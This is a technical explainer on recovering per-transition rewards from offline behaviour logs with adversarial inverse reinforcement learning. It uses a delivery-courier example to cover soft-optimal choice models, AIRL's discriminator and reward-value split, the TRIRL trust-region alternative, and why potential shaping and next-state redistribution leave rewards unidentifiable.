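# Recovering per-transition rewards from offline trajectories by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

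## What it means to infer a reward from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent was trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or step so that an agent seeking a high total would behave roughly as the recorded one did. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's steps from other steps, then derives a reward from the classifier's scores. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced the method for simulated agents that can act in their environment during training. Many records of behaviour, such as treatment decisions, purchase histories and GPS logs, don't allow this because no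 new behaviour can be added to them.

### The pieces of a decision problem

A courier is delivering a van full of parcels. Her *state*, s, is everything about the present that affects what can happen next: the junction where she is waiting, the parcels still on board, and the time of day. An *action*, a, is what she does in that state, such as turning left, and it leads to a next state, s′. The triple (s, a, s′) is a *transition*, and the sequence of transitions from the depot to the last delivery is a *trajectory*. Her *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability that she takes action a in state s. The same turn may lead to a clear street one day and a queue the next, so the description also needs P(s′|s, a), the probability of each next state. Researchers call this description a Markov decision process.

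The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state s and action, so s has to include any other information that matters. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how people choose routes and daily activities, that missing memory, habitual plans and unobserved information can each violate this assumption.

Each transition has a *reward*, which is a number. If the courier cares only about time, the reward is minus the minutes that the step took. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the weight multiplied at each further step by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Three streets that take 4, 6 and 2 minutes have, at γ = 0.9, a return of −4 − 0.9 × 6 − 0.81 × 2 = −11.02. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the courier can expect from there on, and Q(s,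 a) is the return she can expect if she first takes action a. A sensible driver will take a slow lane that opens onto a fast road, because the lane has a good Q despite its poor reward. The reward covers only that step, while Q also counts everything that follows. A record of choices shows neither reward nor value directly, and much of the difficulty of inferring a reward lies in telling the two apart.

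A reward function can depend on all or part of a transition. The simplest form, r(s), depends only on where the courier is, so it can penalise being on a street outside a school. The form r(s, a) also depends on her action, so it can penalise a turn across oncoming traffic without penalising going straight on at the same junction. The fullest form, r(s, a, s′), adds the next state. Ringing a doorbell is the same action in the same state whether or not the customer answers, so only s′ distinguishes a delivery from a wasted stop. A courier who must decide before she knows the outcome can respond only to the average of r(s, a, s′) over the possible next states, so including s′ is much more useful for scoring what actually happened than for explaining her choices.

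Records seldom contain such scores and usually give only results. In chess, which Rawat and Rust (2026) use as an example of a known reward in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and individual moves earn nothing. Delivery data can also rate only the whole route. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) uses real routes from an Amazon research challenge and judges a computed route by how close its sequence comes to highly rated historical ones. A per-transition reward would let a dispatcher see which turn spoiled a poor route and score a van that is still out, neither of which is possible with only a rating for the whole route. It would also help anyone training a new policy, because a single score at the end of the day is a very sparse reward and, as Fu and colleagues note, reinforcement learning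 algorithms are often sensitive to sparse rewards.

### Inferring a reward, or just copying

Ordinary *reinforcement learning* starts from a known reward and looks for a policy with a high return, usually by trial and error. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning instead as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill from examples and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

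The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is to copy the recorded behaviour directly. *Behaviour cloning* fits a policy that predicts the recorded action from the state, much as one would fit a model to label photographs. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, call it simple and often effective for small problems, but its errors compound. If a cloned courier misses one turn, it ends up on a street where the record holds few or no examples. It is then more likely to make another mistake, and can continue this way until it is far from anything in the data.

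Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that inverse reinforcement learning avoids this trouble because it ranks entire trajectories instead of fitting one decision at a time. A planner that has a reward for every street can work out a way back from a wrong turn that no recorded driver ever made. But they also point out that many of the algorithms need an extremely large amount of computation, because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem in each round of fitting, and that the resulting reward still does not specify how to act. They therefore question the need to learn a reward when the aim is only to imitate.

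Probably the best reason to infer a reward is that it may still hold after a change that makes the old behaviour useless. If a bridge closes, a courier's turns from last year are wrong, but the courier's dislike of hills and queues has presumably not changed. Tran and colleagues rightly caution that a reward that reproduces today's routes need not predict what drivers will do after a toll or a closure. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every route is optimal.

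### Choices as probabilities

Strict optimality fits real records poorly. An agent that maximises its return always takes the best action in each state. If one road out of a junction is even slightly better than the other, the model predicts that no courier will ever take the worse road, yet some do. The model therefore gives probability zero to something that happened, which Rawat and Rust describe as statistical degeneracy. A likelihood of zero provides no information about which way to adjust the reward.

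The usual repair is to make better actions more probable instead of certain. A *soft-optimal* policy follows the rule

π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b),

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. If the left-hand road has Q = 2 and the right-hand road Q = 1, the courier goes left with probability e² / (e² + e), about 73%. The Q in this rule already allows for the fact that future choices will be just as imperfect:

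Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

The expectation E is over the possible next states. In the strict version, V(s) would be the largest of the Q-values. Here it is a smooth approximation to that maximum and is always slightly larger. At the courier's junction, V(s) is 2.31 and the maximum is 2. Taking the logarithm of the choice rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and this difference is the *soft advantage* of the action. For the left-hand road it is 2 − 2.31 = −0.31, which is the logarithm of 0.73, the probability of choosing that road.

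Under this rule, every candidate reward implies a probability for every recorded choice. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole record, so inferring a reward becomes the ordinary statistical problem of finding the one that makes the record most probable. A lapse counts against a reward without ruling it out, and counts more heavily the more value would be lost by the lapse under that reward. If couriers go left 73 times in 100, then Q for left exceeds Q for right by log(73/27), or about 1. This is only a difference between two Q-values, and recovering a reward from it takes further work.

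A more general version of the rule divides Q by a temperature σ before exponentiating. A small σ makes the agent nearly deterministic, and a large one makes it nearly random. Setting σ to 1, as is common, scales the inferred rewards relative to the agent's randomness, so they will differ for two couriers who dislike traffic equally if one acts more randomly than the other.

The soft model applies softness to future choices as well as the current one, and this changes its predictions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compares it with a rival that puts the ordinary, strict Q into the same exponential. In the paper's example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Under the rival model, the two possible first moves are equally good, so half the drivers take the lone route and a quarter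 take each of the others. Under the soft model, having two equally good continuations raises the Q of the shared stretch by log 2 (without discounting), so two thirds of the drivers take it and each route gets one third.

They also fit both models to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 held-out trips, the route that the soft model rated most likely matched 78.8% of the distance actually driven. The other model's route matched 77.3%, and the fastest-route model's matched 72.4%. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning preferences, and only a little came from the softer Q.

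Econometricians had been working with the same model for two decades under another name, *dynamic discrete choice*. In their version the courier does maximise her reward every time, but the analyst cannot see part of that reward, such as a private reason to prefer one road on a given morning. If these private shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, her choices appear to the analyst to follow the exponential rule exactly. The machine-learning version replaces the shocks with a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping the agent's choices spread out. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that once the scales match, the two versions share the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so an analyst cannot tell them apart from a log of states and actions. They still differ as psychological explanations.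 Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy, and the private shock is certainly easier to believe of a courier.

Either way the rule is an assumption, and real drivers do not fit it easily. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) cites evidence that drivers keep to the routes they use often, even where these are not shorter or faster. They may do so out of habit, or because they know where to park. A soft-optimal model can represent either explanation only as part of the reward.

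### What "offline" rules out

An *offline dataset* is a fixed log of transitions. Kang writes it as a list of triples (s, a, s′) and stresses that it contains no rewards. Whoever chose the actions followed some *behaviour policy*, which the analyst usually doesn't know. In Kang's setting, that policy belongs to a single expert. A delivery firm's log is likely to be messier, with good and bad couriers mixed together and perhaps a record of how each route ended.

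An offline learner cannot try actions in the environment to collect new trajectories, or ask the expert what she would have done in a state she never reached. This setting is stricter than the one used in much of the research on imitation. Ho and Ermon's algorithm cannot query the expert and receives no reward signal, but it still runs its own policy in the environment. The original version of AIRL does too. Each round of training begins by running the current policy, and the classifier learns to distinguish the resulting trajectories from the expert's. An offline version has to get these comparison trajectories from another source.

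Learning only from recorded data avoids the risks of trial and error. Trial and error is harmless in a simulator, but Rawat and Rust repeat a warning that it can have serious consequences when people are part of the environment, and few hospitals would let a half-trained policy treat patients so that it could learn from the results. The drawback is that recorded data may not cover every transition. If no courier ever took the river road at five o'clock, the log contains no evidence about that transition, and any reward the fitted model assigns to it comes from the form of the model, not from the data.

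### From linear programs to classifiers

Russell posed the problem in 1998, and his 2000 paper with Ng turned it into a linear program. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the program used a rule of thumb, preferring one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. The 2008 taxi study replaced this rule with a probability distribution. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the approach to worlds with chance events, where an agent learns the next state only after it has acted, and derived the soft recursion for Q and V in that setting. Such exact calculation is practical only when the states are few enough to enumerate. Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image generation in 2014, offered a way around this limit. In these, one network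 produces fakes while another, the *discriminator*, learns to tell them from real samples, and each improves against the other. Two 2016 papers applied the idea to behaviour. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, trains a policy to produce steps that the discriminator cannot tell from the expert's, but it yields no reusable reward. Finn and colleagues proved that if the discriminator has access to the generator's probabilities, the adversarial game optimises the same objective as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their result was theoretical and concerned whole trajectories. In 2017, AIRL turned it into a working algorithm that scores single transitions.

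A classifier trained on recorded steps will always produce scores, but it is much less clear what those scores measure. With only a fixed log to learn from, the classifier may learn the reward, or it may learn some mix of reward, value and the habits of whoever made the log. Nobody recorded the true reward, so it is also unclear how to check which of these it has learned.

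## How a classifier is turned into a reward for each transition

A classifier that distinguishes an expert's steps from other steps produces probabilities. AIRL derives rewards from these probabilities using a model of whole trajectories, in which a higher total reward makes a trajectory more probable. The derivation relies at several points on the learner running its own policy in the environment, as it does in the original method.

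### The sum over every possible route

Suppose that each action has only one possible result and that there is no discounting. The soft-optimal rule then gives a trajectory τ the probability

p(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z,

where R(τ) is the sum of its rewards. Z is the sum of exp R over every trajectory that the environment allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A route with a return one unit lower is less probable by a factor of e, about 2.7.

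Fitting a reward R by maximum likelihood means raising the probability of the recorded trajectories. This is difficult because the normalizing constant Z changes whenever R does. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average gradient of R over the recorded trajectories minus its average over the trajectories expected under the current reward. The first average can be computed from the record alone, but the second requires knowing how an agent with the current reward would behave.

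A courier with three choices at each of 40 junctions has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible routes, too many to list. In a small world with known dynamics, the learner doesn't need to list them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that log Z is then the soft value V of the starting state, which dynamic programming can compute. But this requires solving the full planning problem, and the older methods are slow because they do so in every round.

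*Guided cost learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) instead estimates Z from a sample. The learner draws routes from a distribution q that it can evaluate and averages their weights, exp R(τ) / q(τ). The estimate is right on average for any q that covers every route, but a poor q makes it very noisy. Suppose there are only three routes, with exp R equal to 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so that Z is 1.6. If q picks the best route 1% of the time, that route has a weight of 100. Twenty draws will miss it with probability 82%, and the estimate will then be about 0.6. If q is proportional to exp R, every route has a weight of exactly 1.6, so a single draw is enough.

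The ideal sampler is therefore the model p itself, which the learner cannot compute. The learner can get closer to p by training a policy on the current reward plus an entropy bonus. Guided cost learning alternates between improving the reward and improving this policy. As Finn and colleagues explain, it also mixes the expert's trajectories into the sample, because these have a high exp R and an untrained sampler would miss them.

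### What a classifier's odds measure

Classification offers a way to do the same job without computing Z explicitly. Mix equal numbers of trajectories from the expert and from the learner's policy π, and train a discriminator D to estimate the probability that a given trajectory came from the expert. If p_E and p_π are the two trajectory distributions, the best possible discriminator is

D*(τ) = p_E(τ) / (p_E(τ) + p_π(τ)).

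The ideal classifier D* has odds D*/(1 − D*) = p_E/p_π, so its log-odds are log p_E − log p_π. If a route makes up 3% of the expert's trajectories (p_E = 0.03) and 1% of the policy's (p_π = 0.01), D* is 0.75 and the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.10.

Now allow chance back in, and write f(s, a, s′) for a learned score that plays the part of the reward. The model of the expert and the learner's policy give a trajectory these probabilities, where each product runs over its transitions:

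p_f(τ) = (1/Z) p(s₀) Π P(s′|s, a) exp f(s, a, s′)

p_π(τ) = p(s₀) Π P(s′|s, a) π(a|s).

The probability of the starting state and every factor P(s′|s, a) appear in both lines, so they cancel in the ratio. This leaves

log [D(τ) / (1 − D(τ))] = Σ [f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s)] − log Z.

To use this formula, the learner needs only the probabilities with which its own policy chooses actions, which it knows because it runs the policy. It doesn't need a model of the traffic. Finn and colleagues proposed inserting the known part of the ratio, log π, into the discriminator and learning only the rest, whereas an ordinary discriminator would have to learn the entire ratio. The term −log Z is a single number, which the classifier can fit as its bias. Finn and colleagues proved that the Z with the lowest classification loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the kind used in guided cost learning.

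Fu and colleagues named this whole-trajectory version GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning). To their knowledge, they were the first to implement it, and it failed on all but the simplest of their benchmark tasks. One reason is that the differences between expert and policy multiply along a trajectory. If each step is 1.1 times as probable under the expert as under the policy, a trajectory of 100 steps is about 13,800 times as probable, and the ideal D is 0.9999. Small errors in f add up along the trajectory too, so the estimates have high variance. The classifier also has few examples to learn from, since fifty demonstrations give it only fifty positive examples, however long they are. Fu and colleagues found that it easily overfitted and gave the policy a poor signal.

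### Scoring one transition at a time

AIRL keeps the contribution of a single step, f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s), and uses it as the log-odds of a classifier for transitions. Solving for D gives

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)).

The term π(a|s) corrects for how often the current policy takes each action. An action may be common among the generated transitions merely because the policy gives it a high probability, so D compares exp f with that probability.

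The discriminator's loss is the usual cross-entropy for two classes,

L = −E_expert[log D] − E_policy[log(1 − D)].

The expert's transitions are the positive examples and the policy's transitions are the negative examples. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the transition came from the expert and 2.30 if it came from the policy. During this step, the learner adjusts only f and treats π as a known number.

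The policy then trains on the discriminator's log-odds as its reward:

r̂ = log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy. Maximising the sum of r̂ is therefore the same as maximising the sum of f with an entropy bonus. A policy that maximises this objective is, by definition, soft-optimal for the reward f.

Suppose the discriminator gives a transition D = 0.8 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.2. The odds are 4 to 1, so the policy's reward is ln 4 = 1.39. Adding ln π = −1.61 gives f = −0.22, and exp f is 0.8. This positive reward trains the policy to take the action more often. If the action's probability rises to 0.5 while f stays the same, D falls to 0.62 and the policy's reward falls to 0.47. At a probability of 0.8, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0, but f is still −0.22. The policy's reward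 shrinks as the policy improves, so it can't serve as a lasting record of what the expert valued.

The full algorithm alternates between the two kinds of training:

1. Collect the expert's trajectories, and start with an untrained policy π and discriminator D.
2. Run π in the environment to generate new trajectories.
3. Train D by logistic regression to separate the expert's transitions from the new ones.
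4. Score the generated transitions with log D − log(1 − D).
5. Improve π on these scores with any reinforcement learning method that optimises a policy.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Step 3 plays the part of updating the reward in guided cost learning, and step 5 plays the part of improving the sampler.

The choice of log-odds in step 4 matters when episodes can end early. Two other rewards are common in adversarial training: log D, which is always negative and so encourages a policy to end the episode, and −log(1 − D), which is always positive and so encourages it to prolong the episode, whatever else it does. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites an observation by Kostrikov and colleagues that a simulated one-legged hopper appears competent if it receives a fixed positive reward for every step before it falls. AIRL's reward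 is the sum of the two common ones and can have either sign. But its loss excludes everything after the end of an episode, so the discriminator cannot learn what finishing is worth. The primer recommends comparing algorithms on tasks in which every episode has the same length.

### What the discriminator knows at equilibrium

If training succeeds completely, the policy behaves exactly like the expert, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The ideal D is then 1/2 for every transition. By the formula for D, this happens only when exp f equals π(a|s), and π is now the expert's policy π_E. Therefore

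f(s, a, s′) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is the soft advantage. The result assumes that the policy really has matched the expert and that the discriminator is flexible enough to represent this f. It also has an awkward consequence where chance is involved. The soft advantage of ringing a doorbell is a single number, but a score that depends on s′ will generally differ according to whether the customer answers. Fu and colleagues therefore treat f in such environments as an estimate of the advantage from a single sample.

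An agent that receives the soft advantage, log π_E(a|s), as its reward for each action will recover the expert's policy. Because the expert's probabilities add up to 1 in every state, V = 0 solves the soft recursion everywhere, so Q is just the immediate reward and the soft-optimal policy is π_E. The agent doesn't have to plan, since each reward already reflects the expert's planning. But this only works while the expert's plans remain good. If a bridge closes, log π_E still penalises the turn onto the detour because the expert seldom took it. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *entangled* with the environment in which the expert acted.

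Kang points out that the equilibrium contains no new information, since an analyst can estimate log π_E(a|s) by counting choices or fitting a model of them, as econometricians did long before AIRL. Finn and colleagues give a reason to use adversarial training anyway when the policy is too simple to match the expert exactly. Suppose half the drivers pass a traffic island on the left and half on the right, and the policy can express only one preferred steering angle plus some noise. Maximum likelihood will put the preferred angle in the middle, straight at the island, because that covers both groups. Adversarial training tends to settle on one side, which makes its behavior less diverse. This is a good argument for using adversarial training to learn a policy, but a less persuasive one for using it to recover rewards.

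GAIL, the imitation method of Ho and Ermon, shows the difference between these two aims. A policy's *occupancy* is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. GAIL grew out of Ho and Ermon's proof that inverse reinforcement learning with no penalty on the reward, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy. Exact matching is a bad idea with a finite record because it forbids every action the record omits. GAIL therefore minimises a smoother measure of the difference between the policy's occupancy and the expert's, and estimates that measure with a discriminator.

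That discriminator can be any network that takes a state and an action and returns a probability. Its ideal log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the policy's. While the two occupancies differ, the log-odds provide a signal for moving the policy toward the expert. Once they match, the ratio is 1 and the discriminator returns 0.5 everywhere, regardless of the expert's goal. An agent trained from scratch on this final output would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

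AIRL's discriminator also ends at 0.5, where its log-odds are zero. The formula for D makes f the sum of these log-odds and log π, so the information in f comes from log π. Someone with a trained GAIL policy could add log π to GAIL's log-odds and obtain the same soft advantage, but AIRL adds a structure inside f.

### Separating reward from value

The structure in Fu and colleagues' final version is

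f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The functions g and h are two neural networks that train together through the same loss. The first should capture the immediate reward, and the second should capture the soft value of a state. The motivation is that, when each action has only one possible result, the soft advantage has exactly this form:

Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

At the courier's junction, Q is 2 for the left-hand road and 1 for the right. With γ = 0.9, the left-hand road could be slow, with a reward of −0.7, but lead to a junction with a value of 3, since −0.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 2. The right-hand road could have a reward of 0.1 and lead to a junction with a value of 1, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. At equilibrium, someone might read the following quantities from the discriminator.

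| Quantity | Left-hand road | Right-hand road |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 |
| Score f | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| Reward g, if the split is correct | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The score f is higher for the left-hand road, but g is higher for the right-hand road. A dispatcher who wants to know which turns led to good routes could use f. To predict what couriers will do after a bridge closes, she needs to plan again using g. A user who takes "the AIRL reward" from existing code should check which of these numbers it returns.

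The terms in h have little effect on a trajectory's total discounted reward. In that sum, the h of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the h terms of the first and last states remain. This is *potential shaping*, which changes the rewards of individual steps without changing the optimal policy.

The loss does not force the two networks into their intended roles, because the discriminator's output depends only on their combination f. For any h, some g(s, a) gives the correct score when transitions are deterministic. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict g to depend on the state alone when they want a reward that transfers. Even then, g equals the true reward, up to a constant, only under further conditions on the environment.

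### Two approximations in the derivation

The cancellation of the dynamics is exact for whole trajectories, but the step to single transitions is not a consequence of it. Suppose a classifier sees one transition with no information about what came before. The ideal log-odds then depend on how often the expert and the policy produce that transition, by any history and at any time. Each frequency is the frequency of the state multiplied by π_E or π and then by P. P cancels again, but the frequencies of the state do not:

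ideal log-odds = log [π_E(a|s) / π(a|s)] + log [d_E(s) / d_π(s)],

where d_E(s) and d_π(s) are how often the expert and the policy visit s. AIRL's formula has no separate place for the second term, so f has to absorb it. Suppose the expert takes an action with probability 0.8 and the policy with probability 0.2, but the expert also reaches that junction three times as often. The ideal odds are 12 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and f comes out at 0.88 instead of −0.22. Since exp f would be 2.4, f cannot be the logarithm of any probability.

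Kang accepts this objection. He treats the one-step classifier as a *local surrogate* for the true one, justified by the fact that it produces the right updates, and supports this with two identities. First, the log-odds equal f − log π, so the policy optimises f with an entropy bonus. Second, the discriminator's gradient has the same form as the gradient of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, except that a distribution built from the states the current policy visits replaces the distribution the model predicts. The two gradients are equal if the policy already samples faithfully from the model that f defines.

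The reply works well near equilibrium, where the visit frequencies match and the extra term vanishes. It works less well if training stops early or the policy never matches the expert. The score of a transition then depends partly on how the expert reached that state, which is unrelated to how good the action taken there is.

The trajectory model causes a separate problem when outcomes depend on chance. It multiplies the probability of each trajectory by the exponential of its return, which treats the agent as able to make lucky outcomes more likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a choice between a sure path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a state worth −100. Because the shortcut reaches the goal with probability one half, the log weight of that trajectory falls by only log 2, or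 0.69. If later rewards are discounted heavily enough, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although its expected return is always worse. An agent that follows the soft recursion for Q and V averages over both outcomes and avoids this mistake. The primer therefore assumes deterministic environments for its main results about AIRL.

### Instability, and dual ascent as an alternative

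Adversarial training is also unstable. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two causes. The discriminator compares the expert only with the current policy, so its scores are a local correction that may mislead once the policy has changed. The policy also takes only a few gradient steps before the discriminator changes again, so it is never optimal for any particular reward. A very accurate discriminator tends to make training harder, because when it is almost certain about every transition, its scores give little indication of which small change to the policy would help.

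The older, non-adversarial approach, which Ho and Ermon describe as *dual ascent*, does not have this problem. It seeks the most random policy whose occupancy matches the expert's, and the reward for each state and action is the dual variable that enforces the match. The algorithm raises the reward wherever the policy goes less often than the expert and lowers it wherever the policy goes more often, then finds the optimal policy for the new rewards. Every round improves the objective, but finding the optimal policy each time is slow.

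Diwan and colleagues found a cheaper way to take such steps. Their method, TRIRL, still trains a classifier on expert and policy transitions, but uses its log-odds to adjust a reward that persists from round to round. With ρ_E and ρ_π for the two occupancies, the proposed reward is

r_new = (1 − ε) r_old + εβ log(ρ_E / ρ_π),

where ε is the size of the step and β is the weight on matching the expert. The learner then improves the policy on r_new, but only within a *trust region*, a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. The resulting policy is generally not optimal for r_new. The central theorem shows that it is fully optimal for the reward from a smaller step in the same direction, of size ε/(1 + η). The number η measures how strongly the limit held the policy back. The algorithm keeps the policy and shortens the reward step to suit it.

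If a transition has an old reward of 1, β log(ρ_E / ρ_π) is 3, and ε is 0.5, the proposed reward is 2. If η is 4, the corrected step size is 0.1, and the algorithm keeps a reward of 1.2. The correction works because penalising distance from the old policy has the same effect as mixing its log-probabilities into the reward. Since the old policy was soft-optimal for the old reward, those log-probabilities are its soft advantage, which is the old reward plus shaping terms. The new policy is therefore optimal for a weighted average of the old and proposed rewards, which is the reward a shorter step would have produced.

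In principle, each round now improves both the reward and the policy without solving a full reinforcement learning problem. A more accurate classifier also helps, since it is only used to estimate the ratio of occupancies. However, the reward depends on every classifier trained so far, so the practical version stores the most recent ones and compresses the rest into a single network.

The most relevant test for reward recovery froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. On a maze task, TRIRL's reward gave a normalised score of 0.98, against 0.35 for AIRL's, and on a four-legged walking task the scores were 0.63 and 0.10. On the hopper task, AIRL did better during the original training, but its reward was still worse for training a new policy. This is fairly strong evidence that a learned reward can guide a policy during the original training without being a good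 reward for training a new one. However, the version of TRIRL in this test used a reward that was linear in learned features, and that restriction may account for part of the gain. Adding the same trust-region method to GAIL did not produce similar imitation results, so the method alone doesn't explain TRIRL's better imitation.

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar guarantee using a different method. Its theoretical procedure never lowers the likelihood of the expert's behaviour from one update to the next, and its practical algorithm matched or beat leading methods on simulated control tasks and a model of real animal behaviour.

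Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only approximately when neural networks estimate the occupancy ratio. TRIRL removes the adversarial game, but it still needs an environment because each round begins by running the current policy.

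## Which rewards the data cannot tell apart

Many different rewards fit the log perfectly, even if the expert is soft-optimal and the log is long enough to give the exact probability of every action in every state. More data of the same kind therefore does not help. This limit comes from the model of how the expert chooses actions, so it applies to every method of fitting a reward, adversarial or not.

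### Potential shaping and its converse

Take any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step now earns the discounted potential of the state it reaches and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves a strictly optimal policy unchanged, and Kang gives a short proof for the soft-optimal one. Guess that the new Q is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the new V is V(s) − Φ(s). Putting both into the soft recursion gives

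r + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The Φ(s′) terms cancel, so the guess solves the recursion, and for γ below 1 it is the only solution. It lowers Q by the same amount for every action in a state. Choice probabilities depend only on differences in Q between those actions, so they don't change.

The converse also holds. With the dynamics and γ fixed, any two rewards r(s, a) that produce the same soft-optimal policy differ by a shaping term. The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the version for entropy-regularised agents. The argument takes two lines. Because log π = Q − V, every reward that explains the policy π satisfies

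r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where V is the soft value under that reward. Write this down for two rewards and subtract. The log π terms cancel, and what remains is a shaping term whose potential is the difference between the two value functions.

Cao and colleagues also show that V in this formula can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives a valid reward whose value function is V. A town with 1,000 junctions and three turns at each has 3,000 unknown rewards. The log gives only 2,000 independent probabilities, because the three at each junction add up to 1, so one number per junction remains free.

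Choosing V = 0 everywhere gives log π, the equilibrium score of AIRL, which requires no planning. The formula works for every γ from 0 up to 1, so we can't tell from the log whether the expert plans. A patient courier and one who thinks only about the next street can make the same choices if their rewards differ in the right way.

The ambiguity is much larger when the expert is strictly optimal. A reward that gives the same positive value to the best action in every state, and zero to every other action, fits the data whatever that value is. A soft-optimal expert's suboptimal actions narrow the set of possible rewards, because their frequency indicates how much better one action is than another.

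### A branching path

A courier at S can turn left to L or right to R. From either place, one more step takes her to the goal, where the route ends. The table shows the true rewards and a shaped version with Φ(L) = 2 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, at γ = 0.9.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to L | 0 | 1.8 |
| L to goal | 1 | −1 |
| S to R | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| R to goal | 1 | 1 |
| Value of going left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
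| Value of going right | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under the shaped reward, going left is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9, the same as before. A soft-optimal courier turns left 55% of the time under either reward, so we cannot tell from any log of her choices which reward she is optimizing.

However, the two rewards score individual steps very differently. The step from L to the goal is one of the two best on the map under the true reward and the worst under the shaped one, so a dispatcher who wants to know which step spoiled a route would get opposite answers. But the difference in return between two complete routes from the same start is the same under both rewards, because the potentials between the two ends of a route cancel and the potential of a terminal state is zero by convention.

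Now suppose that roadworks turn the left-hand road into a dead end worth 0. Under the true reward, right is still worth 0.7, so the courier should go right, and a soft-optimal courier does so 67% of the time. Someone who stored the shaped reward as a number for each state and action still has 1.8 for turning left. Most of that 1.8 came from the shaping term for reaching L, where the road no longer leads. Because 1.8 is more than 0.7, the new policy turns into the dead end 75% of the time.

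Recomputing the shaping term for the step from S to the dead end would give 0 and lead to the right decision. But the log contains no such step, and a recovered reward does not show which part of the 1.8 was an advance. Fu and colleagues show the same problem with a three-state loop. When they swap the destinations of two actions, an agent using the shaped reward takes a loss on every lap.

### Chance outcomes and missing transitions

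Even more rewards fit the same data when the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose a courier rings a doorbell and the customer answers 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for an answer and 0 for silence averages 0.6, and so does a reward of 0 for an answer and 1.5 for silence. Only the average affects her choice, so she will ring equally often under either reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a change *S′-redistribution*. It can alter r(s, a, s′) in any way that preserves the average over next states for each state and action. This is a serious limit for per-transition rewards, which include s′ in order to distinguish a delivery from a wasted stop. Training a classifier doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the probability of the next state cancels from its ideal log-odds.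 If a trained discriminator scores answered and unanswered doorbells differently, the difference comes from noise or from the form of the network. To learn what the outcomes are worth, an analyst needs other data, such as ratings from people who saw them.

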